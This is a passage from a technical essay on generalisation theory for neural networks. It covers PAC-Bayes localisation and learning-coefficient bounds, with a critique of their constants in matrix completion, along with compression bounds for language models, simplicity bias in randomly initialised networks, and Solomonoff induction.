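λ·log n − λ·log(n/2) = λ·log 2,

or 1.4·λ/n for each of the n/2 samples.

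PAC-Bayes bounds can remove the logarithm in the same way, by starting from a prior that already lies close to the good settings. Suppose the original prior is restricted to the near-optimal set at tolerance 4/n. If the posterior restricts it further to tolerance 1/n, the complexity term is only log(V(4/n)/V(1/n)), which is about λ·log 4 however large n is. The restricted prior is allowed because it depends on the true distribution but not on the sample. Since the true distribution is unknown, a proof has to replace this prior with quantities that the learner can measure. This technique is called localisation. *Risk bounds in linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* (2009) uses it to obtain a rate of order d/n, without the log n, for linear regression with d coefficients.

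Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) gives a general form of localisation. In its local bounds, an effective dimension multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between two inverse temperatures, and this ratio can stay fixed as n grows. Alquier's tutorial relates this dimension to β times the average excess loss under the distribution proportional to φ(w)·exp(−β·K(w)), where K is the excess population loss. By the volume law, this product tends to λ as β grows, but the convergence can be slow. For the cross from the first section, where λ is 1/2, the product is still 0.44 at β = 10⁶. The estimator of the local learning coefficient (LLC) approximates the same product, with the training loss in place of the population loss.

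### Posterior contraction

Bayesian statisticians arrived at the same rate by asking how quickly the posterior concentrates around the truth. In *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* (2000), Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart require the prior to put enough mass near the true distribution. In the notation used here, the distributions within a KL divergence of ε of the truth must have prior mass of at least

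exp(−C·n·ε)

for some constant C. (A similar limit applies to the average squared log ratio.) The reason is that the posterior divides by the evidence. Settings within ε of the truth lose only about n·ε nats of log-likelihood on n samples, so with enough prior mass they keep the evidence above roughly exp(−(C+1)·n·ε). Settings that are many times further away contribute much less than this, and the posterior gives them almost no weight.

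By the volume law, this condition becomes λ·log(1/ε) ≤ C·n·ε, ignoring smaller terms. It holds once ε is of order λ·log n / n, the same rate as in the PAC-Bayes calculation. For λ = 50, C = 1 and a million samples, the smallest ε that satisfies it is about 0.0004.

However, the theorem also limits the number of small balls needed to cover the model. For a bounded model with d parameters, the logarithm of this number can grow like (d/2)·log(1/ε). The proof therefore gives a rate of log n / n in a singular model, but the coefficient is λ in the prior-mass condition and may be d/2 in the covering condition. Another theorem in the same paper uses the same idea as localisation. It compares the prior masses of nested regions instead of requiring a minimum mass, which removes the log n factor for regular models.

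### A finite-sample bound with the learning coefficient

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, combine the PAC-Bayes argument with the volume law. They aim for a guarantee at each sample size, whereas Watanabe's expansion has a random remainder that one can control only in the limit. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, had already given finite-sample bounds on the evidence in terms of λ. Wang and Yang bound the loss on new data instead, and their Gibbs posterior can use losses other than the log loss:

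posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−β·n·Lₙ(w)).

They call β the learning rate, but it plays the role of an inverse temperature. They also replace the Bernstein condition with one that works for unbounded losses. Let D(w) be the loss of w minus the loss of a best setting on one random data point, so that its average is K(w). The condition is

average of exp(t·(D(w) − K(w))) ≤ exp(t²·v·K(w)/2)

for all t between −t₀ and t₀, where t₀ is a positive constant. It implies that the variance of D(w) is at most v·K(w) and also restricts large deviations.

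With squared loss, for example, a prediction that misses the true mean by Δ gives a D of Δ² minus twice the noise times Δ, so the noise has less effect as the prediction improves. Wang and Yang show that v = 32B² + 4σ² suffices if predictions lie between −B and B and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ². For logistic loss, they verify the condition only near the best predictor, although the proof of their theorem uses it for every setting in the prior. Since they also assume bounded outputs, a larger v should make the condition hold for all of these settings.

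### Replacing the empirical risk with the population risk

The volume law describes K(w), but the measured excess loss Kₙ(w), the average of D(w) over the n samples, depends on the noise in the data. Watanabe's proof connects the two using Hironaka's coordinates and a limit theorem for the noise. Wang and Yang instead use two inequalities that hold at every n.

They first fix one setting w. Because the samples are independent, their condition implies that the average of

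exp(−β·n·Kₙ(w) + (1 − βv/2)·β·n·K(w))

over datasets is at most 1. It stays at most 1 after averaging over the prior. A variational formula by Donsker and Varadhan then replaces the average over the prior with an average over any other distribution, at the cost of a KL term. By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

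(1 − βv/2) · (average K under the Gibbs posterior) ≤ (average Kₙ under ρ) + (KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ)) / (βn)

for any ρ, because the Gibbs posterior minimises the right-hand side.

The right-hand side still contains Kₙ. But ρ can now be a fixed distribution that does not depend on the data. Running the same argument with the opposite sign in the exponent gives

(average Kₙ under ρ) ≤ (1 + βv/2) · (average K under ρ) + (KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ)) / (βn).

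Combining the two leaves only the population loss and the KL term on the right-hand side. The restricted prior would give the rate λ·log n / n. Wang and Yang instead choose the distribution that minimizes the sum, which is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−b·n·K(w)) with b = (1 + βv/2)·β/2. The sum then becomes minus the logarithm of the integral of φ(w)·exp(−b·n·K(w)). This is the noise-free integral derived from the volume law in the section on Bayesian inference, with b·n in place of n.

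Their Theorem 5 follows. If β is less than both 2/v and t₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average excess loss of the Gibbs posterior is at most

2 / ((1 − βv/2)·β·n) · [λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀].

The drawback of avoiding the limit theorem is the factor in front, which is smallest at β = 1/v, where it equals 4v/n. C₀ does not depend on n, but it depends on the prior and the geometry of the model, so it can grow with the number of weights. The paper's introduction describes the bounds as depending solely on λ, but this is true only of how they grow with n.

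The theorem assumes independent samples, which a later section's bound for inference over programs does not need.

### The matrix-completion example

Getting an explicit constant requires choosing a model. Wang and Yang work out the constant for matrix completion, the problem of recovering a whole matrix from noisy values of some of its entries. In a recommender system, for example, the rows might be users and the columns films. The model writes a d₁ × d₂ matrix as the product of a d₁ × H matrix and an H × d₂ matrix, while the true matrix has a rank r below H. Each sample is one randomly chosen entry plus noise, and the excess loss is the mean squared error per entry.

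The learning coefficient has the same form as in reduced-rank regression. (For odd values of H + d₁ + d₂ + r, one of the cases in the theorem has a sign error. It would give 21.75 instead of 22 for the rank-0 network in the earlier table. The proof ends with the same wrong formula, but the step just before it is correct and gives 22.) When H is at most d₁ − d₂ + r, the formula is

λ = (H·d₂ − H·r + d₁·r) / 2, with m = 1.

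With 1,000 users, 50 films, H = 20 and a true rank of 5, λ is 2,950. The model has 21,000 weights, so the classical value would be half that, 10,500.

Twice λ is 5,900. Specifying a rank-5 matrix of this size takes 5 · (1,000 + 50 − 5) = 5,225 numbers. The other 675 effective parameters come from the model's 15 spare columns in the tall factor and 15 spare rows in the wide one, whose product must stay close to zero. Constraining the spare rows takes the fewest conditions, 15 · 45 = 675, and the spare columns can then have almost any values. Constraining the spare columns instead would take 15 · 995 = 14,925 conditions.

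At a million samples, λ·log n is about 41,000 nats, compared with 145,000 for the classical count. But the theorem's constant is much larger than both. Wang and Yang give its order as H²·(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, and H²·(d₁ + d₂) is 420,000 even before multiplying by the logarithm. The end of their proof has an explicit expression, and its main term is

9·(H − r + 2)²·(d₁ + d₂ − r)·log(2·r·d₁·d₂),

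which is about 36 million nats. The leading term would equal this only if log n were about 12,000, and no dataset will ever be that large.

The factor in front makes the bound worse. If the entries lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has variance 1, then v is 36 and the smallest possible factor is 144/n. The following table compares the resulting bounds on the mean squared error with simple reference values for a million samples, or about 20 observations per entry.

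| Quantity | Mean squared error per entry |
|---|---|
| Large-sample Bayesian prediction, 2λ/n | 0.006 |
| Averaging the observations of each entry | 0.05 |
| Largest possible error | 4 |
| Theorem, leading term only | 5.9 |
| Theorem with the explicit constant | about 5,100 |

(The last row leaves out terms that depend on the true matrix, the prior density and δ.)

Even without the constant, the bound is vacuous because it exceeds the largest error possible under the assumptions. Smaller noise would not fix this, because the leading term would still be 5.2 times the square of the largest allowed entry, and the error cannot exceed four times that square.

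The theorem's constant is probably an artefact of the proof, which changes coordinates 16 times and uses a crude inequality at each step. A much simpler argument, which counts every weight and ignores the singular geometry, gives a total about 370 times smaller than that constant. Suppose that the prior is uniform over weights between −1 and 1, that the true factors have zeros in the spare positions, that the true weights stay at least 0.01 away from their limits, and that the true matrix entries stay at least 0.11 away from theirs. Let ρ be uniform over all settings in which every weight is within 0.01 of its true value. The KL term is then 21,000 · log 100, or about 97,000 nats, and the rise in loss adds fewer than 30.

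Wang and Yang claim that their bounds are substantially tighter than classical ones, but they support this by comparing λ with parameter counts, which only compares how the bounds grow with n. Replacing 10,500 with 2,950 lowers the log n term by 104,000 nats at a million samples, which would be a substantial improvement if the constants were similar. The theorem proves the right growth rate but not a tight bound at any realistic sample size. The paper also presents its framework as suited to models with more weights than data, where the constant matters most because log n is small compared with the number of weights. Their bound for ReLU networks uses the smallest network that computes the true function to limit λ, but it leaves the constant unspecified.

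### Compression bounds for real networks

Researchers have obtained useful error bounds for real networks by measuring code length directly instead of using λ. They compress a trained network, count the bits and insert the count into the bound for a single classifier. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 by searching for the distribution over weights that minimises the PAC-Bayes bound. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used standard compression tools to get non-vacuous bounds for the image classifiers LeNet-5 and MobileNet, the latter on ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million training images. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed an error rate of at most 40.9% for a MobileViT network on ImageNet, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among its 1,000 classes.

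Compression bounds hold for any training method, because the union bound covers every codeword at once. Gibbs-posterior bounds don't cover a network trained by gradient descent. However, a compression bound applies to the compressed network, which may perform slightly differently from the original.

For language models, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, developed a bound that takes the variance of the loss into account. They studied models with the compute-optimal ratio of training data to weights, about 20 tokens per weight. The bound depends on C, the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Apart from a term for the variance of the loss and a small one for the failure probability, the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most

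C·log(vocabulary size) + √(2C).

For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this gives the following gaps.

| Code length per weight | C (nats per token) | Gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.55 | 7.1 |
| 4 bits | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| 1 bit | 0.035 | 0.6 |

Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the bound for uncompressed 16-bit weights is not very informative for a typical model. Finzi and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits and found that larger models lose less accuracy when rounded, so the bound improves with scale even though the number of weights per token stays the same.

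Rounding cannot compress a model much below one bit per weight, however little the model has learned. Qiu and colleagues avoid this limit by encoding the training process instead of the final weights. The prequential code from an earlier section also encodes the training process, but it transmits the exact training data as well. For real text, most of its length is therefore the entropy of the data, which does not measure what the model learned.

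Requential coding removes most of the entropy. A student model generates candidate batches of training data from its own distribution. A teacher model, which trains on real data, selects one batch so that the chosen data look like samples from the teacher. Relative entropy coding records only the position of the selected batch, and the student trains on that batch. The receiver starts from the same student and random seed, so it can repeat every step without the teacher. Each step takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is small if the two models predict similar data.

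Qiu and colleagues compared the codes on models with 100 million weights that they trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The code length per token was one to two orders of magnitude lower than for prequential coding. For compute-optimal language models, the code takes about one bit per weight, and the bound is better than an idealised bound that assumes rounding to 4 bits loses no accuracy. Larger models need fewer bits per weight, so the guarantee improves with scale. When they trained on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the code length rose faster than the training loss fell, and the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

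Transmitting a large model this way is infeasible because the sender would need a number of candidate batches exponential in the KL divergence, but the bound only requires that a short code exists. Qiu and colleagues compute the code's length by sampling the batches directly from the teacher, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher.

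Fine-tuning can also shorten the code. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies models that learn from automatically checked answers. The sender and the receiver share the pre-trained model, so the code describes only a compressed change to its weights. The prior gives more probability to changes with shorter descriptions. As in localisation, the prior starts close to good solutions, so the bound includes only the bits needed to describe the remaining change.

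The leading term, λ·log n, may capture little of a network's complexity. Urdshals and colleagues estimated local learning coefficients (LLCs) in the hundreds for Pythia models. With an LLC of 300 and Pythia's roughly 300 billion training tokens, λ·log n is about 7,900 nats, or 1.4 kilobytes. At one bit per weight, a model with a billion weights takes 125 megabytes. Since 1.4 kilobytes could not plausibly specify such a model, either the estimates are far too low or nearly all of the code length is in the constant that the leading term leaves out.

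A PAC-Bayes bound doesn't need this split because −log V(ε) already includes the constant. The local volumes that Scherlis and Belrose estimate include it too. If their method underestimates a volume, a guarantee based on that estimate is weaker but still valid.

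## Do random parameters tend to give simple functions?

The probability P(f) that a network with random weights computes a function f is the prior mass of all the parameter settings that compute f. If P(f) is larger for simple functions, a smooth prior over the weights favours simple functions before any training. Experiments on small networks show this preference, which can be very strong. However, it depends on the architecture and the scale of the weights, and the learning coefficient λ doesn't measure it.

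### Sampling networks with seven inputs

The clearest experiment uses functions small enough to write out in full. A function from seven binary inputs to one binary output can be written as a list of 128 outputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings of a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which has about 2,000 weights and biases and can express almost all of these functions.

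If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function at rank r has probability

P = 1 / (88.7 · r).

The number 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, and it makes the probabilities add up to about 1, so the curve has no adjustable parameters. The most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the least common would be about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is extrapolated. By the same formula, a function that appears about once in ten billion draws has a rank of about 100 million, so the experiment does not directly test the remaining 30 orders of magnitude in rank.

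To find out whether the common functions are simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and measured its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each of which is the shortest one that has not appeared earlier in the string. The complexity is

log₂(string length) · (average number of words, reading forwards and backwards),

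except that a constant string gets log₂(string length), which is 7 here. For example, the function that copies its first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. The algorithm cuts this into three words, so the complexity is 7 · 3 = 21.

All the functions with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Other complexity measures gave similar results, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and the sensitivity of its output to changes in the input. The plots omit functions that appeared only once, because their estimated probability is one divided by the number of samples, but their true probability may be far lower.

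Lempel-Ziv complexity is a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, partly because it depends on the order of the input strings. In numerical order, the function that copies the third input bit has a complexity of 28, while the function that copies the first has 21. But random weights have the same distribution for every input bit, so a network copies the third bit exactly as often as the first.

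### The coding-theorem bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues draw their explanation from the theory of computation. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* illustrates the idea with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey at a typewriter with M keys types a particular string of 1,000 digits with probability 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. If a computer runs what the monkey types, the monkey only has to type a 21-character command that prints "01" 500 times, so the probability of getting that output is at least 1/M²¹.

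Levin made this precise for universal machines whose programs mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. If such a machine reads random bits, the probability P(x) that it prints x satisfies

2^(−C(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−C(x)+k),

where C(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity for this kind of machine and k does not depend on x. The lower bound is easy, because the random bits can happen to be the shortest program for x. The upper bound is harder to prove.

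A network is not a universal machine, but Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give a version of the upper bound that holds for any computable map from inputs to outputs. For a network, the inputs of this map are settings of the weights and the outputs are functions. The proof describes a program that prints f:

1. The program lists all settings of the weights, to some finite precision, and works out which function each one computes.
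2. It uses this table to calculate the probability of every function, and builds a code in which f has a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits.
3. It reads the codeword for f and prints f.

The program may take longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Its length is −log₂ P(f) plus a constant k for everything else, including the description of the architecture. The complexity of f is at most this length, and so

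P(f) ≤ 2^(−C(f)+k).

By the code-length rule, if the shared code is based on the network's prior, a function with a large prior mass has a short description.

C(f) is uncomputable and k is unknown, so Dingle and colleagues replace the inequality with a practical version:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·C̃(f) − b).

Here C̃ is an approximation such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. They estimate a by assuming that the bound falls to the average probability, one divided by the number of possible outputs, at the highest complexity, and they set b to zero by default. The practical version fits several very different systems, including RNA folding and a model of financial trading.

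### What the bound does and does not prove

Only the inequality with k is a theorem, and for functions of seven inputs it probably places no limit on the probability. C(f) is at most about 128 for these functions, and a program that builds a network, samples its weights and decodes a codeword is likely to be longer than 128 bits. If k exceeds 128, the right-hand side is greater than 1. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are unknown, and conjecture that the result still holds approximately far outside the range where they can prove it.

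Even without the constant, the bound would not imply that random networks favour simple functions, because a map that gave every function the same probability, 2⁻¹²⁸, would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues write that the arguments "do not prove that maps are biased" and imply only that any bias must follow the bound. The evidence that networks are biased comes from the sampling experiment.

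Dingle and colleagues expect the practical bound to work when a map meets five conditions. The map must be nonlinear, have many more inputs than outputs, and have a large number of outputs. It must not mainly produce pseudorandom strings, which have short programs but look complex to a compressor. It must also be simple compared with its outputs. The researchers illustrate this last condition with a map that multiplies a 32-bit string by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix of random 1s and −1s, then replaces each result with 1 if it is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Some outputs were far more probable than others, but probability did not correlate with complexity. When they built the matrix from a single simple row, shifting it by one place each time, the map favored simple outputs.

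A network that classifies images can fail this condition too. Valle Pérez and colleagues also sampled the labels that a convolutional network with random weights gives to 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A description of the map from weights to labels has to include the images, which take about 25 million bits uncompressed, while the labels take at most 1,000 bits. The theorem still limits the complexity of the labels given the images, but this is very different from the complexity of the labels as a string. They therefore used another measure, the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of images with a nearby image that gets a different label. Labelings with a higher ratio were less likely.

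There is also no lower bound, so a simple function can be very improbable. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds many such cases, including in a single-layer network with seven inputs and 3-bit weights. The parameter settings that produce these functions are also unusually simple. For example, suppose a network has 2³⁰ possible settings, and a function with a complexity of 5 bits has probability 2⁻²⁰. Then 2¹⁰ settings compute it. One can specify any of them by naming the function, which takes 5 bits, and giving the setting's position in the list of those 2¹⁰, which takes 10. That is about 15 bits, plus a constant, while a typical setting takes 30. So a simple function is improbable only if it requires weights with a special pattern.

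### Weakening the preference

Even if random networks favour each simple function over each complex one, there are more complex functions, with about 2^C functions of complexity C. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that if each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−C), this growth cancels exactly, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. Similarly, under Zipf's law each doubling of the rank adds the same share of the total probability, 1/128.

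Suppose there are 2^C functions at each complexity C from 0 to 127, and each function has probability proportional to 2^(−αC). The table below shows how sensitive the result is to α.

| α | Simplest function's advantage over the most complex | Chance that a random network has complexity below 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2.6 × 10³⁴ | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00000002% |

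With α = 0.9, each simple function is still far more probable than each complex one, but a random draw almost always gives a complex function because there are so many more complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions in real networks by increasing σ_w, the scale of the random weights. Their networks had 10 layers and tanh activations, which limit each unit's output to between −1 and 1, and they varied σ_w from 1 to 8. Theory predicts that if σ_w is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs have unrelated outputs, which physicists call the chaotic regime. At σ_w = 1, every level of complexity was about equally likely. At σ_w = 8, randomly drawn functions were mostly complex, although the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function.

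They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data, and one picked at random would do no better than guessing on the test inputs. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. The σ_w = 1 networks usually found functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks found more complex ones.

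This is better evidence than a correlation between probability and complexity, because Mingard and colleagues changed the prior and the errors changed with it. Changing σ_w also changes how training proceeds, so the prior might not be the cause. To check, they predicted the results from the prior alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs matches m random training examples with probability about (1 − e)^m. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied the average by the prior probability of that complexity. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks for both values of σ_w. These results don't settle whether gradient training samples from the prior in general.

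### Images

The same pattern appears on image data, although it is harder to measure. When Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, test error rose with σ_w and with the number of layers. Random networks with larger σ_w also had higher critical sample ratios.

Valle Pérez and colleagues asked how likely a random network is to label an entire training set correctly. This probability is far too small to estimate by sampling. But an infinitely wide network with random weights is a Gaussian process, a well-understood distribution over functions, and they used it to approximate the probability. Putting the result into a PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on the expected error of a Bayesian learner that samples its parameters from the posterior. The table gives their results for a convolutional network trained on 10,000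 images divided into two classes. The last column converts each bound back into the negative logarithm of the probability, which would be 6,931 nats for random guessing.

| Dataset | Test error | Bound | Implied −log probability of the labels (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | about 1,400 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | about 1,900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | about 6,600 |

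The prior therefore suits digits and clothing far better than photographs. For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the bound on the error is 51.8%, though the trained network's error was 34%. The bound corresponds to about 7,300 nats, so the prior gives the correct labels a lower probability than tossing a coin for each image would. The bounds depend on the weight scale chosen for the Gaussian process. With the scale measured in trained networks, which was about ten times smaller, they were above 50% on all the datasets.

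### Simple for which network?

The preference for simple functions depends on the design of the network. For ReLU networks, Mingard and colleagues found that σ_w hardly matters. When the network has no biases, this is because ReLU units have a scaling symmetry, so rescaling all the weights by a positive factor never changes the sign of the output. With biases, rescaling the weights only changes how much the biases matter. Tanh units lack this scaling symmetry.

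Depth also affects how simple the functions are. In the seven-input experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues, going from no hidden layers to two gave more complex functions, probably because the network could express more of them. Going from two layers to eight moved the distribution back towards simpler functions. In tanh networks in the chaotic regime, however, adding layers makes the functions more complex. *Neural Redshift* (2024) concludes from networks with random weights that each architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. By this account, a bias towards simplicity is a property of popular architectures, not of neural networks in general.

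Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), makes the dependence on architecture explicit. It proves that fully connected networks with discrete weights correspond one-to-one to Boolean expressions in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF expression is an OR of terms, each an AND of inputs or their negations, such as "(x₁ and not x₃) or x₂". Mingard shows that P(f) falls exponentially with the length of the shortest DNF for f. This length also corresponds to the smallest weight norm with which the network can compute f.

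A simpler model than the networks in the thesis shows why short expressions have more prior mass. Suppose a network has three inputs and four hidden units. Each unit is off with probability ½. Otherwise it computes a random AND term, in which each input appears as it is, negated or not at all, with equal probability. The network's output is the OR of its units. There are 256 possible functions, so their average probability is 0.4%.

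- The function that copies x₁ needs only one unit. The others can be off or compute any term that includes x₁, because "x₁ or (x₁ and x₂)" is the same as x₁. Counting all the combinations gives a probability of 2.5%.
- The parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, needs all four units. Each has to compute a different term that mentions all three inputs. The probability is 24/54⁴, or about 0.0003%.

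So copying x₁ is almost 9,000 times as likely as parity, because it leaves most of the network free to vary.

Parity has low Kolmogorov complexity but a long DNF. A one-line program computes it for any number of inputs. With seven inputs, though, its shortest DNF has 64 terms, the most any seven-input function needs, and each term uses all seven inputs. These networks tend to give functions that are simple in the sense of having a short DNF, and some functions with short programs are among the least probable.

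The thesis also reports that the priors of many architectures follow Zipf's law, and argues that efficient learning requires this. A learner cannot reduce its error to zero if probability falls more slowly with rank, and it underfits many targets if probability falls faster. This part of the thesis draws on a paper that was unpublished in October 2025.

### The slope and the offset

Singular learning theory suggests that all these results occur because simple functions have small learning coefficients and so occupy more volume. Zach Furman, who worked with Lau on the local learning coefficient, largely agrees that the theory explains the bias, but warns in a 2026 online discussion that the argument needs more steps and can become circular. If "simple" just means "has a small learning coefficient", it is trivially true that the theory favours simple solutions. The experiments avoid this circularity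 because they measure simplicity by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is defined without reference to volume, but they don't show whether the learning coefficient is the reason for the result.

Take the volume law from the first section and let V(ε) be the prior mass of the settings whose predictions are within a KL divergence of ε of one particular function's predictions. Taking logarithms gives

−log V(ε) = λ · log(1/ε) − (m−1) · log log(1/ε) − log c.

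Apart from the small middle term, this is a straight line in log(1/ε), with slope λ and offset −log c. A function can therefore occupy little volume either because its volume shrinks quickly as the tolerance falls (large λ) or because its volume is small to begin with (small c).

Suppose function A has λ = 2 and c = 10⁻⁶, function B has λ = 3 and c = 1, and both have multiplicity 1.

| Tolerance ε | V(ε) for A | V(ε) for B | More probable |
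|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | B, by a factor of 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹² | B, by a factor of 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | equal |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²⁴ | A, by a factor of 100 |

A is simpler in the sense that it has the lower learning coefficient, but a random setting is more likely to land near B at every tolerance above 10⁻⁶. The same happens in Bayesian inference. If A and B fit the data equally well, the evidence integral from the second section is about 2 · 10⁻⁶ · n⁻² for A and 6 · n⁻³ for B, so B has the higher posterior probability until there are about three million samples.

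### Thresholded outputs

In the seven-input experiments, the slope is zero because every function that the network can compute occupies a region of positive volume. The network's raw output is a real number that changes continuously with the weights, and the experiment turns it into 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a setting of the weights computes f and none of its 128 raw outputs is exactly zero, a small enough change in the weights leaves every sign the same, so every setting in a small ball around it also computes f. If some raw outputs are exactly zero, slightly lowering the bias of the output unit makes them negative without changing the other signs. The new setting still computes f and has no zero outputs, so the same argument applies to it.

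If loss is the fraction of the 128 inputs on which a parameter setting disagrees with f, then at any tolerance ε below 1/128 the near-optimal set contains exactly the settings that compute f. Its prior mass stays at P(f) as ε shrinks, so the exponent λ is 0 for every function and the constant c is P(f). The theorem that λ is positive doesn't apply here, because it requires an analytic loss and the error rate is discontinuous. The most and least probable functions differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude, and all of that difference is in c, which the asymptotic theory drops.

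The cross from the first section is a small example. Its two weights range from −1 to 1, and its mean output is w₁·w₂. Suppose the network's answer is 1 if this product is greater than ½, and 0 otherwise. The answer is 1 on 7.7% of the square and 0 on the other 92.3%. Random weights are therefore 12 times as likely to give 0 as 1, although both answers have an exponent of 0.

The two kinds of preference also respond differently to data. If two thresholded functions both match all n training examples, the odds between them equal the ratio of their prior probabilities, whatever n is. A difference in λ instead makes the odds grow like a power of n.

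Networks usually train on a log loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities and not only on the thresholded answers. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 compute the same thresholded function f, but they represent different distributions, which can have different learning coefficients λ. So P(f) sums the prior mass around many distributions, and f has no single λ.

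With a log loss, both the slope and the offset affect which solution has the higher posterior probability. The seven-input prior spans about 89 nats. At a million samples, where log n is 13.8, a difference of 6.4 in the learning coefficient λ has the same effect as that full span. When solutions differ by less than that in λ, the offset can determine which is more probable.

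## Can learning with a network be treated as inference over programs?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting data by applying Bayes' rule to all computer programs at once. The total error of this method is at most about the length of the shortest program that describes the source of the data. Bayesian learning with a network has a similar limit, with the logarithm of a volume in weight space in place of the program's length. Nobody has shown that functions with short programs always have large volumes, and the claim is probably false for networks in general.

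### Solomonoff induction

Take a universal machine that reads its input one bit at a time and writes output that it can never erase. Feed it coin tosses. The probability that its output begins with a string z is

M(z) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over every program p that makes the machine print z, and the length counts only the bits that the machine has read by the time it finishes z. To predict the next bit, one compares M(z followed by 1) with M(z followed by 0). This is Solomonoff induction.

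M is also a weighted average over all the predictors that programs can define. A predictor whose shortest program is K bits long has a weight of about 2^(−K). As with the Bayesian mixture code, the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so M assigns the data at least about 2^(−K) times the probability that this predictor assigns them. M's total log loss is therefore at most about K bits higher than the predictor's, on any data of any length. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states the general result that a Bayesian mixture's excess loss over any of its members is at most the negative logarithm of that member's weight.

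If the predictor is the true source μ, this also limits how wrong the predicted probabilities can be. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) bounds the total expected squared error by O(K(μ)), where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. For binary data, the squared error of a prediction is at most 0.35 times its KL divergence in bits. With a source of 1,000 bits, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 350, so on average at most about 35,000 predictions are off by more than 0.1, even in an infinite sequence.

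No algorithm can learn to predict every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most ½. A program can compute this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step. A network together with its training procedure is a computable predictor, so there is always some computable sequence that it never learns to predict. At best, networks can approximate Solomonoff induction on the sources that matter in practice.

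### Where the preference for short programs comes from

In the formula for M, the factor 2^(−length) comes from the coin tosses. Bushnaq (2025), in the Goodfire AI post *From SLT to AIT*, points out that the same preference for predictors with short programs appears if all programs have the same length T and the prior is uniform. Suppose the shortest program for some predictor has C bits, and the machine never reads the bits after it. The other T − C bits can then take any values, so at least 2^(T−C) of the 2^T programs make the same predictions, and together they have at least 2^(−C) of the prior probability.

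With T = 1,000, a predictor with a 100-bit program has at least 2⁹⁰⁰ copies. If a predictor needs 120 bits and its only copies come from filling the unused bits, it has 2⁸⁸⁰, about a million times fewer.

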